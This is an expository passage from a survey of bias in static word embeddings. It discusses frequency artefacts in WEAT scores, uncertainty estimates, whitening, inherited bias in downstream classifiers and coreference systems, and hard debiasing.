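If frequency affects the scores, a test can find a stereotype that isn't in the text. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini and colleagues tested this directly. They shuffled all the words of Wikipedia, which kept each word's frequency but destroyed its contexts, and trained GloVe and skip-gram vectors on the result.

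The shuffled text contains no stereotypes, yet common words still leaned male in both sets of vectors. The effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. In GloVe, rare words leaned female. This is probably because vectors encode how common a word is, which puts "he" closer to other common words. The public files show related patterns. In the Google News file, the shift towards male is mainly in the 100 most frequent words.

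Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, then changed the frequency of one word at a time. They deleted sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia until only about 10,000 occurrences remained, while "she" still occurred more than three million times. The three methods reacted differently:

- in GloVe, common words moved towards the common pronoun and rare words towards the rare one
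- in fastText, every group of words leaned female on average once "he" was rare enough
- in skip-gram, only common words moved much.

In the altered GloVe vectors, "war" and "battle" looked more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could look male. The researchers got similar results when they changed the frequency of "european" relative to "african", and of "poor" relative to "rich".

No real corpus has 330 times as many occurrences of "she" as of "he", so word frequency should cause smaller errors in the public pre-trained embeddings than it does at that ratio. Frequency also can't easily explain a difference between two words that are about equally common. But it is a serious problem for claims about the whole vocabulary, such as the finding that 77 per cent of the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe lean male.

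An alternative is to calculate the PMI difference from co-occurrence counts, without using the vectors. In the shuffled text, this measure leaned slightly male at all frequencies but showed no clear trend. However, it only counts direct co-occurrence, so it misses associations that come from shared neighbours.

Rarity could also affect the results for race, because African American names are less common than European American names in most American text. van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained one Word2Vec model on tweets from all the areas, then trained a copy further on 500,000 tweets from each area. For each copy they ran the WEAT on names and compared the score with other measures of racial bias in the area:

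| Measure of racial bias | Association with the WEAT score | After adjusting for the frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Association Test | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Feeling warmer towards white people | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 |

All the associations in the middle column were statistically significant, but three were in the opposite direction from what was expected. Areas with more racial resentment had less biased vectors. None of the associations was significant after the adjustment.

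van Loon and colleagues explained this by the fact that people use positive words more often than negative ones. Vectors tend to group common words together and rare words together, so a rare name can end up near negative words whatever people write about its owners. Where few Black Americans live, their names are rare on Twitter and the WEAT score rises.

They called the anti-Black bias in their data a complete artefact, which goes further than their evidence. The adjustment shows that name frequency explains the differences between areas, but it doesn't show that the association would be zero if the names were equally common. They also didn't test a public embedding file. Rarity could push a name towards "awful" or "nasty", but it doesn't explain why the Google News file links the names of Black men to violent robbery and a group of continental European names to tax evasion. Frequency probably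 inflates the race scores, but by an unknown amount.

### Uncertainty in each vector

A word that occurs 50 times has a less reliable vector than one that occurs a million times, but the published files list 300 numbers for each, with no margin of error. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) introduces GloVe-V, a method that estimates this margin for each GloVe vector.

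They began by treating the neighbour vectors and bias terms as fixed after training, as Brunet and colleagues did when tracing bias to newspaper articles. Finding one word's vector then becomes an ordinary regression, in which the vector w is chosen to predict the logarithms of the word's co-occurrence counts. The prediction errors show how uncertain the vector is:

variance of w = σ² × [Σ f(X) × v vᵀ]⁻¹, summed over all the word's neighbours

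Here σ² measures how badly the vector predicts the counts, f(X) is GloVe's weight for each count, and v is a neighbour's vector. v vᵀ is a table of the products of every pair of numbers in v. Each additional neighbour increases the sum, and inverting a larger sum gives a smaller variance, so words with many neighbours have more precise vectors.

A researcher can estimate the uncertainty in a bias score by drawing many slightly different versions of each vector from this distribution and recalculating the score each time. WEAT's permutation test doesn't measure this uncertainty, because it shuffles the target words but treats every vector as exact.

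Vallebueno and colleagues tried the method on GloVe vectors trained on American texts from 1900 to 1999. All three gender stereotypes appeared. The link between men and careers had the highest d, significantly higher than the link between men and mathematics (p < 0.001) but not clearly higher than the link between men and science (p = 0.11). A ranking of stereotypes by their d values can therefore be partly noise.

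The researchers also compared how close Asian and white surnames were to 20 words that portray people as outsiders, such as "devious" and "bizarre". The association with Asian surnames was stronger when the surnames were more common. The most common ones included "Mao" and "Mohammed", which often refer to historical figures. Researchers usually drop rare surnames because their vectors are unreliable, but here that would have exaggerated the bias. GloVe-V lets researchers keep the rare surnames and report a wider margin of error.

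When the team calculated the score for each decade separately, they found no significant trend. This casts some doubt on the decline that Garg and colleagues reported over the twentieth century, but doesn't refute it. Garg and colleagues used Word2Vec vectors. Splitting a corpus into decades also leaves less text for each estimate, so noise could hide a real trend.

GloVe-V needs the co-occurrence counts, so a downloaded file of vectors isn't enough. It works only for GloVe, and only for words that appear near more distinct words than their vectors have numbers. In a *New York Times* corpus, it covered 36 per cent of words when vectors had 300 numbers and 96 per cent when they had 50. It also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of documents and training settings, so the true margins of error are probably wider than its estimates.

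### Vectors that share a direction

Cosine similarity works best when vectors spread out evenly in all directions. If they all point in roughly the same direction, unrelated words look similar. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. If we add a third coordinate of 3 to both, the cosine of (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) is 0.90. The same change raises the cosine of the opposite vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) from −1 to 0.80.

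WEAT subtracts one similarity from another, so the common direction would have little effect on it if every word shared that direction equally. But if one group of names has a larger component in that direction than another, the groups' cosines with "pleasant" can differ for reasons unrelated to meaning.

In August 2026, Ono, Ross and Saiki published a correction for this in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*. Anisotropy is the technical term for the uneven spread. They used a method called whitening:

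1. Take a large sample of vectors from the file and calculate their average, μ.
2. Subtract μ from every vector, which removes the shared part.
3. Measure how widely the vectors spread in each direction, and summarise this in a table called the covariance matrix, Σ.
4. Shrink the directions with a wide spread and stretch those with a narrow one, until all are equal.

Whitening replaces each word vector x with z = Σ^(−1/2) × (x − μ), where μ is the mean vector and Σ is the covariance matrix. It lowered the average cosine between random pairs of words from 0.19 to 0.04 in the 100-dimensional GloVe file trained on 6 billion tokens, and from 0.06 to 0.01 in the Google News file.

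The table shows the effect size d before and after whitening, with an asterisk for results that were not statistically significant:

| Test | GloVe 6B | Word2Vec Google News |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.17 → 1.18 | 1.54 → 1.32 |
| Instruments and weapons | 1.30 → 1.16 | 1.63 → 1.03 |
| European American and African American names, first test | 0.95 → 0.24* | 0.67 → 0.22* |
| The same, second test | 1.32 → 0.81 | 1.31 → 0.78 |
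| The same, third test | 1.32 → 0.81 | 1.31 → 0.78 |
| Men with careers, women with family | 1.72 → 1.63 | 1.89 → 1.81 |
| Men with mathematics, women with the arts | 1.28 → 1.27 | 0.97 → 0.09* |
| Men with science, women with the arts | 1.09 → 0.94 | 1.14 → 0.59* |
| Mental and physical illness | 1.30 → 1.08 | 1.38 → 1.14 |
| Young and old names | 0.75* → 0.39* | 0.72* → 0.33* |

The score for careers and family hardly changed. All the race scores fell sharply, and the first race test was no longer significant in either file. The second and third remained significant, but they probably shouldn't count as two separate results. They are supposed to use different pleasant and unpleasant words, yet the two tests have identical scores in each file. The researchers may have run the same lists twice.

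The drop in the race scores fits the evidence on frequency. Valentini and colleagues found that the two directions in which vectors vary most are closely related to word frequency, and whitening shrinks such directions. If rarity had inflated the race scores, we would expect whitening to lower them. But Ono and colleagues didn't test this explanation and said the cause was unclear.

Whitening can also weaken associations that are certainly real. In the Google News file, it lowered the score for musical instruments and weapons from 1.63 to 1.03. The researchers therefore checked whether whitened cosines agreed better with human ratings of how related two words are. They did for GloVe, where the correlation on one standard list rose from 0.48 to 0.59. For Google News, the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.66 on that list and rose from 0.44 to 0.47 on another. This makes the correction more convincing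 for GloVe. The disappearance of the mathematics and science results from Google News after whitening is only weak evidence that those stereotypes were never there.

Across seven models, including BERT and GPT-2, whitening removed 12 significant results and created 10 new ones, out of 70 possible. Ono and colleagues warned against concluding that the models are less biased than people thought, and advised reporting scores both with and without whitening. They didn't test the 840-billion-token GloVe file used for the best-known results.

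### What "harmful" adds to "associated"

Even a perfectly accurate score would show only that the vectors associate two groups of words, not that the association is harmful. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many gave vague or inconsistent reasons for their work. The papers' methods for measuring bias often didn't match those reasons. They recommended that researchers state what kinds of system behaviour are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why.

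If an embedding places "nurse" close to "she", a recruitment program that uses it could rank a man lower for a nursing job. For a historian who studies newspapers, the same link is useful evidence and harms nobody. The cosine similarity is identical in both cases, so the harm depends on how the embedding is used. Finding out whether a higher bias score leads to a less fair program requires testing the program.

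Some papers on word vectors do answer Blodgett and colleagues' questions. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of a search engine that ranks John's page above Mary's, which shows who loses out and how. A list of offensive analogies doesn't show this by itself.

WEAT's resemblance to the Implicit Association Test doesn't establish that its results can be trusted, because psychologists disagree about what that test shows. Critics question whether a person's score is stable over time, how well it predicts behaviour, and whether it reflects personal prejudice or only familiarity with a stereotype. If it mostly reflects familiarity, the similar results from word vectors make sense, since vectors also pick up associations common in a culture. But then neither test is good evidence that anyone holds the prejudice.

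### Which findings hold up best

The table ranks the main findings, starting with the most secure:

| Finding | Evidence in its favour | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Men with careers, women with family | d stays above 1.6 after whitening; GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText agree | Lists of only eight words |
| Occupations that lean female or male | Rankings agree between files and match employment figures | Pronoun frequency can move the neutral point |
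| African American names further from pleasant words | Many word lists agree; part of the effect survives whitening | Rarity of the names |
| Muslims with violence and terrorism | Seven files and many word lists agree on the negative association | No test of frequency or whitening |
| Men with mathematics and science | Hardly changes in whitened GloVe | Not significant in whitened Google News |
| Common words lean male | Appears in GloVe and fastText | Shuffled text gives a similar pattern |
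| Old names with unpleasant words | Significant in the 840-billion-token GloVe file | Not significant in the two files above, even before whitening |

The order of the third and fourth findings is debatable. The result for African American names ranks higher because it held up, though in a weaker form, under a difficult test, the whitening study. The result for Muslims might hold up just as well, but that study covered only the ten original WEAT tests, none of which concerns religion.

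The link between mental illness and temporary things isn't in the table because most of the words used to represent mental illness describe ordinary sadness. Its scores alone would put it near the top, since d stayed above 1 in both files.

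## Do systems built on the vectors inherit the stereotypes?

Systems built on word vectors often inherit stereotypes from them. In experiments, sentiment classifiers gave African American and foreign names lower scores than other names. A program that works out whom a pronoun refers to relied less on gender stereotypes after researchers changed its vectors. But these systems also learn stereotypes from their own training data, and vectors with a lower bias score do not reliably make them fairer.

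### How a classifier comes to mark down a name

A simple sentiment classifier multiplies each number in a word's vector by a weight and adds up the results:

score(x) = a · x + b

Here x is the vector, a is the list of weights and b is a constant. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the word is positive, so a score of zero means that positive and negative are equally likely. The program adjusts a and b until the scores fit the labels in its training data, which are words that people have labelled positive or negative.

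Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and training a sentiment classifier on words such as "joy" and "rotten" produced the weights (2, −1) and a constant of 0. A name at (1, 0.5) would score 1.5, which gives it an 82 per cent probability of being positive. A name at (−0.5, 1) would score −2, which gives it a 12 per cent probability. Neither name was in the training data, but the classifier applies the same weights to every vector, so a name that lies among unpleasant words gets a score like theirs.

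Robyn Speer built a classifier of this kind in 2017 for a tutorial, ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. (ConceptNet, which she works on, is a database of how words relate to one another.) She took the easiest option at every step. She downloaded the 42-billion-token GloVe file, trained the classifier on a well-known list of positive and negative words, and scored a sentence by averaging the scores of its words. On listed words that she had held back from training, the classifier was right 95 per cent of the time. It then gave these scores:

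| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| This example is pretty cool | 3.89 |
| Meh, this example sucks | −1.18 |
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

The four sentences about names differ only in the name. Each has four words, and averaging their scores shrinks the difference between names to a quarter of its size, so the scores of "Emily" and "Shaniqua" must be about 10.8 apart. That is roughly the distance between "world-famous" (6.9) and "fragile" (−4.0).

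The list of positive and negative words doesn't rate names or cuisines, so these differences came from the vectors. A program that only counted words on the list would have treated all four names alike. Speer also added 800 neutral words to the training data, but the results were much the same.

She had first noticed the problem while analysing restaurant reviews, when Mexican restaurants got lower scores for no good reason. In another post on ConceptNet's blog that year, she explained that the system had learned the word "Mexican" from web text, where it appears disproportionately often with "illegal", and so treated it as negative.

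To measure the bias, Speer scored 153 names typical of white, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim people. A name's group explained 21 per cent of the variation in the scores, a result that would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. She summarised the bias with the F-statistic, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. The F-statistic was 13.0 for GloVe and 15.6 for the Google News file.

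F was 3.8 for ConceptNet's own vectors, which had been through a step meant to reduce such associations. Accuracy on the listed words rose to 97 per cent, and Speer concluded that accuracy and fairness do not trade off. However, ConceptNet also adds information from its database to the vectors, which could explain the higher accuracy.

Part of the gap may arise because some of the Black names on her list, such as "Percell" and "Teretha", are rare. Either way, a message can get a low score because of the customer's name.

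Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in word embeddings*, ran a similar test in German. They trained one set of GloVe vectors on the German Wikipedia and another on Facebook and Twitter content about Germany's six main political parties. They then trained a sentiment classifier and gave it first names typical of nine groups, including Germans, Turks, Poles and Arabs. A first name is neither positive nor negative, so every name should have scored about zero. The classifier rated German names as positive and foreign names as negative, and it reproduced the vectors' difference between men and women unchanged.

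Correcting the bias in the classifier's weights worked much better than correcting it in the vectors. The classifier had picked up further associations that the correction to the vectors had missed.

Inherited bias can also be useful. When Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues trained programs to recognise sexist comments on the parties' Facebook pages, the programs did better if the bias in their vectors resembled the bias in the comments. One that used vectors trained on sexist comments was 92 per cent accurate.

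### Predicting occupations from biographies

Recruiters often search the web for candidates, and a program that recognises people's occupations could save them time. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, tested this task on 397,340 English biographies from web pages, covering 28 occupations. They removed the first sentence, which named the occupation, and trained three classifiers to predict it from the rest:

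- a simple classifier that records only which words appear in the biography
- a simple classifier that averages the fastText vectors of those words
- a neural network that takes the fastText vectors in order and learns which words to weight most.

For each occupation, they calculated the percentage of women that the classifier recognised correctly and subtracted the percentage for men. They repeated this after "scrubbing" the biographies, that is, deleting first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mr". Lastly, they removed the first names, swapped the other gendered words for their opposites, and counted how many predictions changed. The two middle columns show how closely the gap followed the percentage of women in each occupation:

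| Classifier | Correlation, full text | Correlation, scrubbed text | Predictions changed by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Averaged fastText vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Neural network with fastText vectors | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

All three recognised women best in the occupations where women were already common. If an employer used such a program to find candidates, the imbalance would grow:

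share of women among those recognised = share of women in the occupation × (rate for women / rate for everyone)

Women made up 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data. The words-only classifier recognised 54.5 per cent of the female surgeons and 71 per cent of the male ones, so women made up 11.6 per cent of the surgeons it correctly identified. In a simulation where each round of candidates came from the previous round's correct predictions, the minority's share kept shrinking.

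The surgeon result does not come from pre-trained vectors, because the words-only classifier doesn't use any. That classifier's correlations are also about as high as those of the other two. A classifier could learn from the biographies alone that surgeons are usually men, so replacing the vectors could not have removed the problem.

The vectors still had some effect. Swapping the gendered words changed more than twice as many predictions in the system that used averaged vectors as in the one that used only words. But the neural network, which used the same vectors, changed its predictions least often, so the effect depends on how a system uses them.

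A further test separates the effect of the vectors from that of the training data more cleanly. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained the neural network on scrubbed biographies, which don't contain the word "she", and then tested it on biographies that do. This network gave "she" much more weight than the network trained on full biographies did. The researchers attributed this to the vectors. "She" has a vector similar to those of words that remained in the training text, such as "women" and "mother", so what the network learned about those words also applied to "she".

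Those remaining words also explain why scrubbing didn't remove the gap. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, a neural network still guessed the person's gender correctly from the scrubbed text 68 per cent of the time, using words such as "husband".

### Working out whom a pronoun refers to

Coreference resolution is the task of finding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 test sentences about 40 occupations. A typical sentence is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." A second version replaces "he" with "she". The pronoun refers to the physician in both, but only the first fits the stereotype that physicians are men. A fair system should do equally well on both.

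The researchers tested a neural system that used GloVe vectors. They also retrained it with debiased GloVe vectors, with extra training text in which men and women had swapped places, or with both. The table shows the system's score out of 100 on sentences like the one about the physician, where grammar alone doesn't settle the answer:

| Version of the system | Sentences that fit the stereotype | Sentences that go against it |
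|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 49.4 |
| Placeholders instead of names in the training text | 73.5 | 51.2 |
| Placeholders and debiased GloVe | 67.2 | 59.3 |
| Placeholders and swapped text | 65.1 | 59.2 |
| Placeholders, debiased GloVe and swapped text | 63.9 | 62.8 |

The placeholders were necessary because swapping "his" for "her" would otherwise produce sentences such as "John went to her house". The second row, where the gap was about 22 points, is therefore the right baseline. Debiased vectors alone reduced the gap to about 8 points, swapped text alone to about 6, and the two together to about 1. The system's score on ordinary text hardly changed.

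This is strong evidence that the vectors contributed to the bias, since nothing else differed between the second and third rows. But we can't split the gap into a part due to the vectors and a part due to the training text, because the two reductions, of about 14 and 16 points, add up to more than the original gap. The bias may depend on both sources together. The system can learn from the training text to match pronouns with occupations of the same gender, and get from the vectors which gender each occupation leans towards. Changing either source would then weaken the bias.

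OntoNotes, the collection of text that the system learned from, was unbalanced by gender. More than 80 per cent of the people and things referred to by gendered pronouns were male, and references to males were more than twice as likely to include a job title than references to females.

The most biased of the three systems that Zhao and colleagues tested was an older one that used fixed rules instead of word vectors. It scored 76.7 on sentences that fit the stereotype and 37.5 on those that didn't. Older systems of this sort relied on lists of how often each noun appears in male and female contexts, and those lists can contain the same stereotypes.

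WinoBias is deliberately difficult. Reversing the genders in ordinary OntoNotes text lowered the neural system's score only from 66.4 to 65.9, which was not a significant change. The system seems to rely on stereotypes mainly when a sentence offers few other clues.

Later coreference systems combined static vectors with contextual ones. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) reports that debiasing only the static vectors in such a system reduced the gap on WinoBias.

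### Drawing conclusions from a sentence

In *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, Sunipa Dev and colleagues tested for gender stereotypes in a program that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The program used GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl, and its judgments had already linked Muslims with dishonesty.

One program built on word vectors judges whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. "The driver owns a cabinet" doesn't specify the driver's gender, but the program's favoured answer was that "The man owns a cabinet" followed from it (with a probability of 0.50) and that "The woman owns a cabinet" contradicted it (0.65). The test used more than two million such pairs, generated from 164 occupations. The right answer was always "neither", but the program chose it for only 39 per cent of the pairs. On ordinary test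 sentences, it was right 87 per cent of the time.

The 39 per cent figure probably overstates the gender bias. It includes every wrong answer, even when the program makes the same mistake about the man and the woman. The artificial sentences may also be harder than the ordinary ones. The driver example is better evidence, because the answer changed with the gender.

To find out how much of the problem came from the vectors, the researchers removed the he–she direction from all of them and retrained the program. It then chose "neither" for 52 per cent of the pairs. Removing a random direction instead gave about 41 per cent, so the improvement didn't come merely from disturbing the vectors. Accuracy on ordinary sentences rose slightly, from 87.0 to 87.2 per cent.

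A similar change for nationality reduced one of the program's worst errors. Before the change, the program gave an average probability of 99 per cent that a statement about an Iraqi person followed from the same statement about a rude person. Afterwards the average was 63 per cent, which is still very high for a conclusion that doesn't follow.

Dev and colleagues argued that the bias that disappeared must have come from the vectors, because they had changed nothing else. The remaining bias could also have come from the vectors, or from the half a million or so sentence pairs the program was trained on. Earlier researchers had found stereotypes about gender, race and age in those sentence pairs.

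### From experiments to products

These results all come from experiments, and none is a record of harm to an actual person. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined the search engine that ranks John's page above Mary's, and De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated the shrinking share of women in their candidate pool. These cases show how harm could arise but don't measure how often it does.

The best-known dispute about a product in use concerns Perspective API, a Google service that scores how "toxic" online comments are. In ConceptNet's *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*, Speer argued that it had learned the same biases as Word2Vec. She later admitted getting some details wrong, but pointed to an Engadget article that confirmed the problem with further examples.

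The Perspective team accepted that names such as "DeShawn" got higher toxicity scores, but denied any inherent bias against non-white names. They attributed the scores to how the system handled words missing from its vocabulary. Speer noted that the vocabulary included all the names typical of white Americans. Either way, the product treated people's names unequally, but nobody in this dispute showed that a published Word2Vec, GloVe or fastText file was the cause.

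Few published studies seem to trace harm in a product to a specific embedding file. For example, Díaz and colleagues found age bias in several finished sentiment tools but didn't link it to particular vectors. The shortage of published cases is only weak evidence that such harm is rare, because outsiders can test a product's output but usually can't see which vectors it contains, if any.

### Does a lower bias score make a system fairer?

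WEAT is an intrinsic measure of bias, calculated from the vectors alone. An extrinsic measure, such as the gap on WinoBias, compares how well a finished system works for different groups. Debiasing researchers often assume that reducing the intrinsic measure will also reduce the extrinsic one.

The pronoun and inference experiments support this assumption, but an experiment on biographies contradicts it. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained a neural network on De-Arteaga and colleagues' data with 100-number GloVe vectors. Bolukbasi had co-invented the debiasing method that they tested. The middle column shows the gap between the percentages of women and men recognised correctly, averaged over occupations. The last column shows how often a second classifier could guess a person's gender from the network's internal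 summary of the biography:

| Vectors | Average gap | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Debiased, except for gendered words such as "she" | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Debiased, including gendered words | 6.9 points | 66% |

The standard debiasing method, in the second row, made the system less fair. About 95 per cent of the words in a biography are not gendered by definition, but each has a small gender component in the original vectors. Together, these components are noise that partly hides the gender signal from "she" or "he". Debiasing the neutral words removes the noise but not the signal, so the network can identify women more easily and use their gender to predict their occupations.

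Removing the gender direction from every word, without the method's second step of matching up pairs such as "he" and "she", gave a gap of 10.3 points. This was wider than the gap with the original vectors, even though every word would then score zero on that direction. Prost and colleagues gave no margins of error, so small differences in the table may be noise.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the assumption on a much larger scale, with hundreds of trained models. They used English and Spanish, Word2Vec (skip-gram) and fastText, and two kinds of task: coreference resolution and the detection of hate speech. Each experiment followed the same steps:

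1. Train vectors on text suited to the task, Wikipedia for coreference and tweets for hate speech.
2. Make the vectors less biased or more biased, either by deleting up to 5 per cent of the training text or by moving the finished vectors.
3. Calculate the WEAT effect size.
4. Train a system on the vectors and measure how much better it works for one group than for another.
5. Repeat at different levels of bias, and calculate the correlation between the two measures.

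They measured the difference between groups in two ways. Precision is the percentage of the system's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the percentage of real cases that it finds. A hate-speech detector with low precision censors harmless messages, while one with low recall leaves abuse online. If WEAT predicted unfairness, every experiment should have shown a clear positive correlation:

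| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Coreference in English, gender | Moderate positive correlation with Word2Vec, none with fastText |
| Hate speech in English, gender | No overall correlation |
| Hate speech in Spanish, women | No positive correlation; a moderate negative one for precision with fastText |
| Hate speech in Spanish, migrants | No overall correlation; a few positive or negative ones in particular settings |

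The English hate-speech results combine two opposite trends in recall. A lower WEAT score tended to go with a smaller gap when the researchers adjusted the finished vectors, but with a larger gap when they deleted training text. A developer who relied on WEAT could therefore make a system less fair while the score improved.

The bias also depended on the training method, even before the researchers changed anything. With fastText vectors, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women. With Word2Vec vectors trained on the same tweets, precision was 4 points lower for hate speech aimed at men.

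Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that nobody should use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing, and advised developers to test the finished system directly. They counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences. They still considered WEAT a good tool for studying bias in human writing.

Their vectors were trained on much less text than the public ones. The English tweets came to about 38 million words, compared with 27 billion tokens for the GloVe Twitter file, so some of the unpredictability may come from poor vectors. They also didn't test GloVe. The Spanish results are based on fewer data points, partly because the researchers had to rewrite the word lists. In the existing translation, nearly all the nouns for both science and the arts were grammatically feminine, which made the scores misleading.

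### Testing the same words in both places

The main reply is that WEAT and the tasks were measuring different stereotypes. One WEAT test, for example, compares mathematics and the arts, while WinoBias concerns physicians and secretaries. A system could become fairer about one and not the other. Katô and Miyao (2024) therefore repeated the English experiments with word lists matched to each task, in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. For WinoBias, they compared its stereotypically male and female occupations with "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose words typical of hateful and harmless tweets, and words typical of each group.

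They generated 45 sets of vectors with different levels of bias, again using skip-gram and fastText, and added a test for race. It compared how well a hate-speech detector worked on tweets in white-sounding and African-American-sounding English. The table shows the range of rank correlations between the WEAT effect size and the unfairness of the finished system:

| Task | Matched word lists | Standard WEAT lists |
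|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

In coreference resolution, WEAT predicted the system's bias well for both Word2Vec and fastText when it used the right words. RNSB, which is based on a sentiment classifier, correlated with that bias less strongly (0.56 to 0.67).

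Matching the words made little difference for hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggested, without direct evidence, that this is because the two tasks differ. A coreference system has to connect one word with another, such as "she" with "physician", and WEAT measures much the same connection. But a hate speech detector has to judge the whole message, because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

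The contrast in the first row needs careful reading because Katô and Miyao changed the word lists both when they measured the bias and when they altered it. For the standard tests, they altered the vectors for words related to careers, families, mathematics, science and the arts. For the matched test, they altered the vectors for the occupations themselves. Altering the vector for "algebra" would hardly affect whether a system links "she" to "physician". The strong correlation therefore applies when developers know exactly which words matter to their system and change those words, which a general bias score for a published file doesn't identify.

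Even when the matched WEAT test showed no bias in the vectors (an effect size of 0), the coreference system scored about 10 points higher on sentences that fit the stereotype than on sentences that went against it. Katô and Miyao warned developers not to use WEAT as a substitute for WinoBias, because doing so could lead them to underestimate the bias.

*Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) also supports the more pessimistic view. It reports that static vectors debiased for several social categories at once had little effect on bias in a program that classified comments as toxic, a task close to hate-speech detection.

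Most later research on this question concerns language models, where the choice of test material also matters. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with several extrinsic ones when researchers calculated both kinds from the same dataset. With a different dataset for the intrinsic measure, the correlation practically vanished (r² = 0.025). *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews the evidence on language models and finds weak links in some studies and stronger ones in others, such as studies of text summarisation.

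## Can the associations be removed?

The associations can be removed only in part. A few lines of arithmetic can make "nurse" exactly as close to "he" as to "she", and the vectors stay about as useful as before. But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", and a classifier can often tell from a word's vector whether the word was originally closer to "he" or "she". More thorough methods require retraining or reduce accuracy somewhat, and most researchers have tested them only on gender.

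### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues devised the best-known method, hard debiasing, and applied it to the Google News file. It works on finished vectors, so users don't need the corpus:

1. Find the gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he", as when measuring bias.
2. Neutralise: remove the gender component from every word that has no gender by definition, and scale the result back to length 1.
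3. Equalise: make the two words of a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" identical in everything except gender, and place them at equal distances on opposite sides of zero.

Suppose a vector has only two numbers, and the first is the gender component. Removing that component changes "nurse" from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), and rescaling the result to length 1 gives (0, 1).

Neutralising alone doesn't make "nurse" equally close to every pair. Let "grandmother" be (0.28, 0.96) and "grandfather" (−0.6, 0.8). The new vector for "nurse" has a cosine of 0.96 with "grandmother" and 0.80 with "grandfather". Equalising gives both grandparents the average of their second numbers, 0.88, and then sets the gender components so that each vector has length 1. "Grandmother" becomes (0.47, 0.88) and "grandfather" (−0.47, 0.88), so "nurse" has a cosine of 0.88 with both. The general formula is:

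new w = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × (w_g − μ_g) / ‖w_g − μ_g‖

Here μ is the average of the pair, ν is that average without its gender component, and the subscript g marks a gender component. Subtracting μ_g matters because some pairs aren't centred on zero. For example, "male" and "female" both fall on the female side, so without the subtraction they would end up with the same vector.

In the pre-trained embeddings, "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". Equalising removes that difference, but it also removes useful ones. For example, "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", is also a verb meaning to exempt existing cases from a regulation.

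Someone also has to decide which words are neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to identify 218 gendered words in a vocabulary of 26,377, and treated clothing words such as "vest" as neutral. They then trained a classifier on this list to extend it to 6,449 of the three million words in the full file, and the method neutralises the rest.

After hard debiasing, the share of the top 150 she–he analogies that crowd workers judged to be stereotypes fell from 19 to 6 per cent. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Hostess–bartender and ballerina–dancer were among the analogies that remained, because "hostess" and "ballerina" are on the list of gendered words, which the neutralising step skips. Accuracy on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0 per cent, and scores on two word-similarity tests changed by less than half a point.

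A milder version, soft debiasing, looks for a single transformation of all the vectors that makes this total as small as possible:

change in the similarities between words + λ × remaining gender component of neutral words

A very large λ gives the same result as neutralising. Bolukbasi and colleagues set λ to 0.2, and soft debiasing removed fewer stereotyped analogies than hard debiasing.

They also credited Schmidt, who had independently noticed the bias and proposed a simpler remedy in 2015. He removed several gender directions, one for each pair of words, from the whole vocabulary. He aimed to eliminate gender altogether, whereas hard debiasing keeps the difference between "king" and "queen".

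### More than two groups

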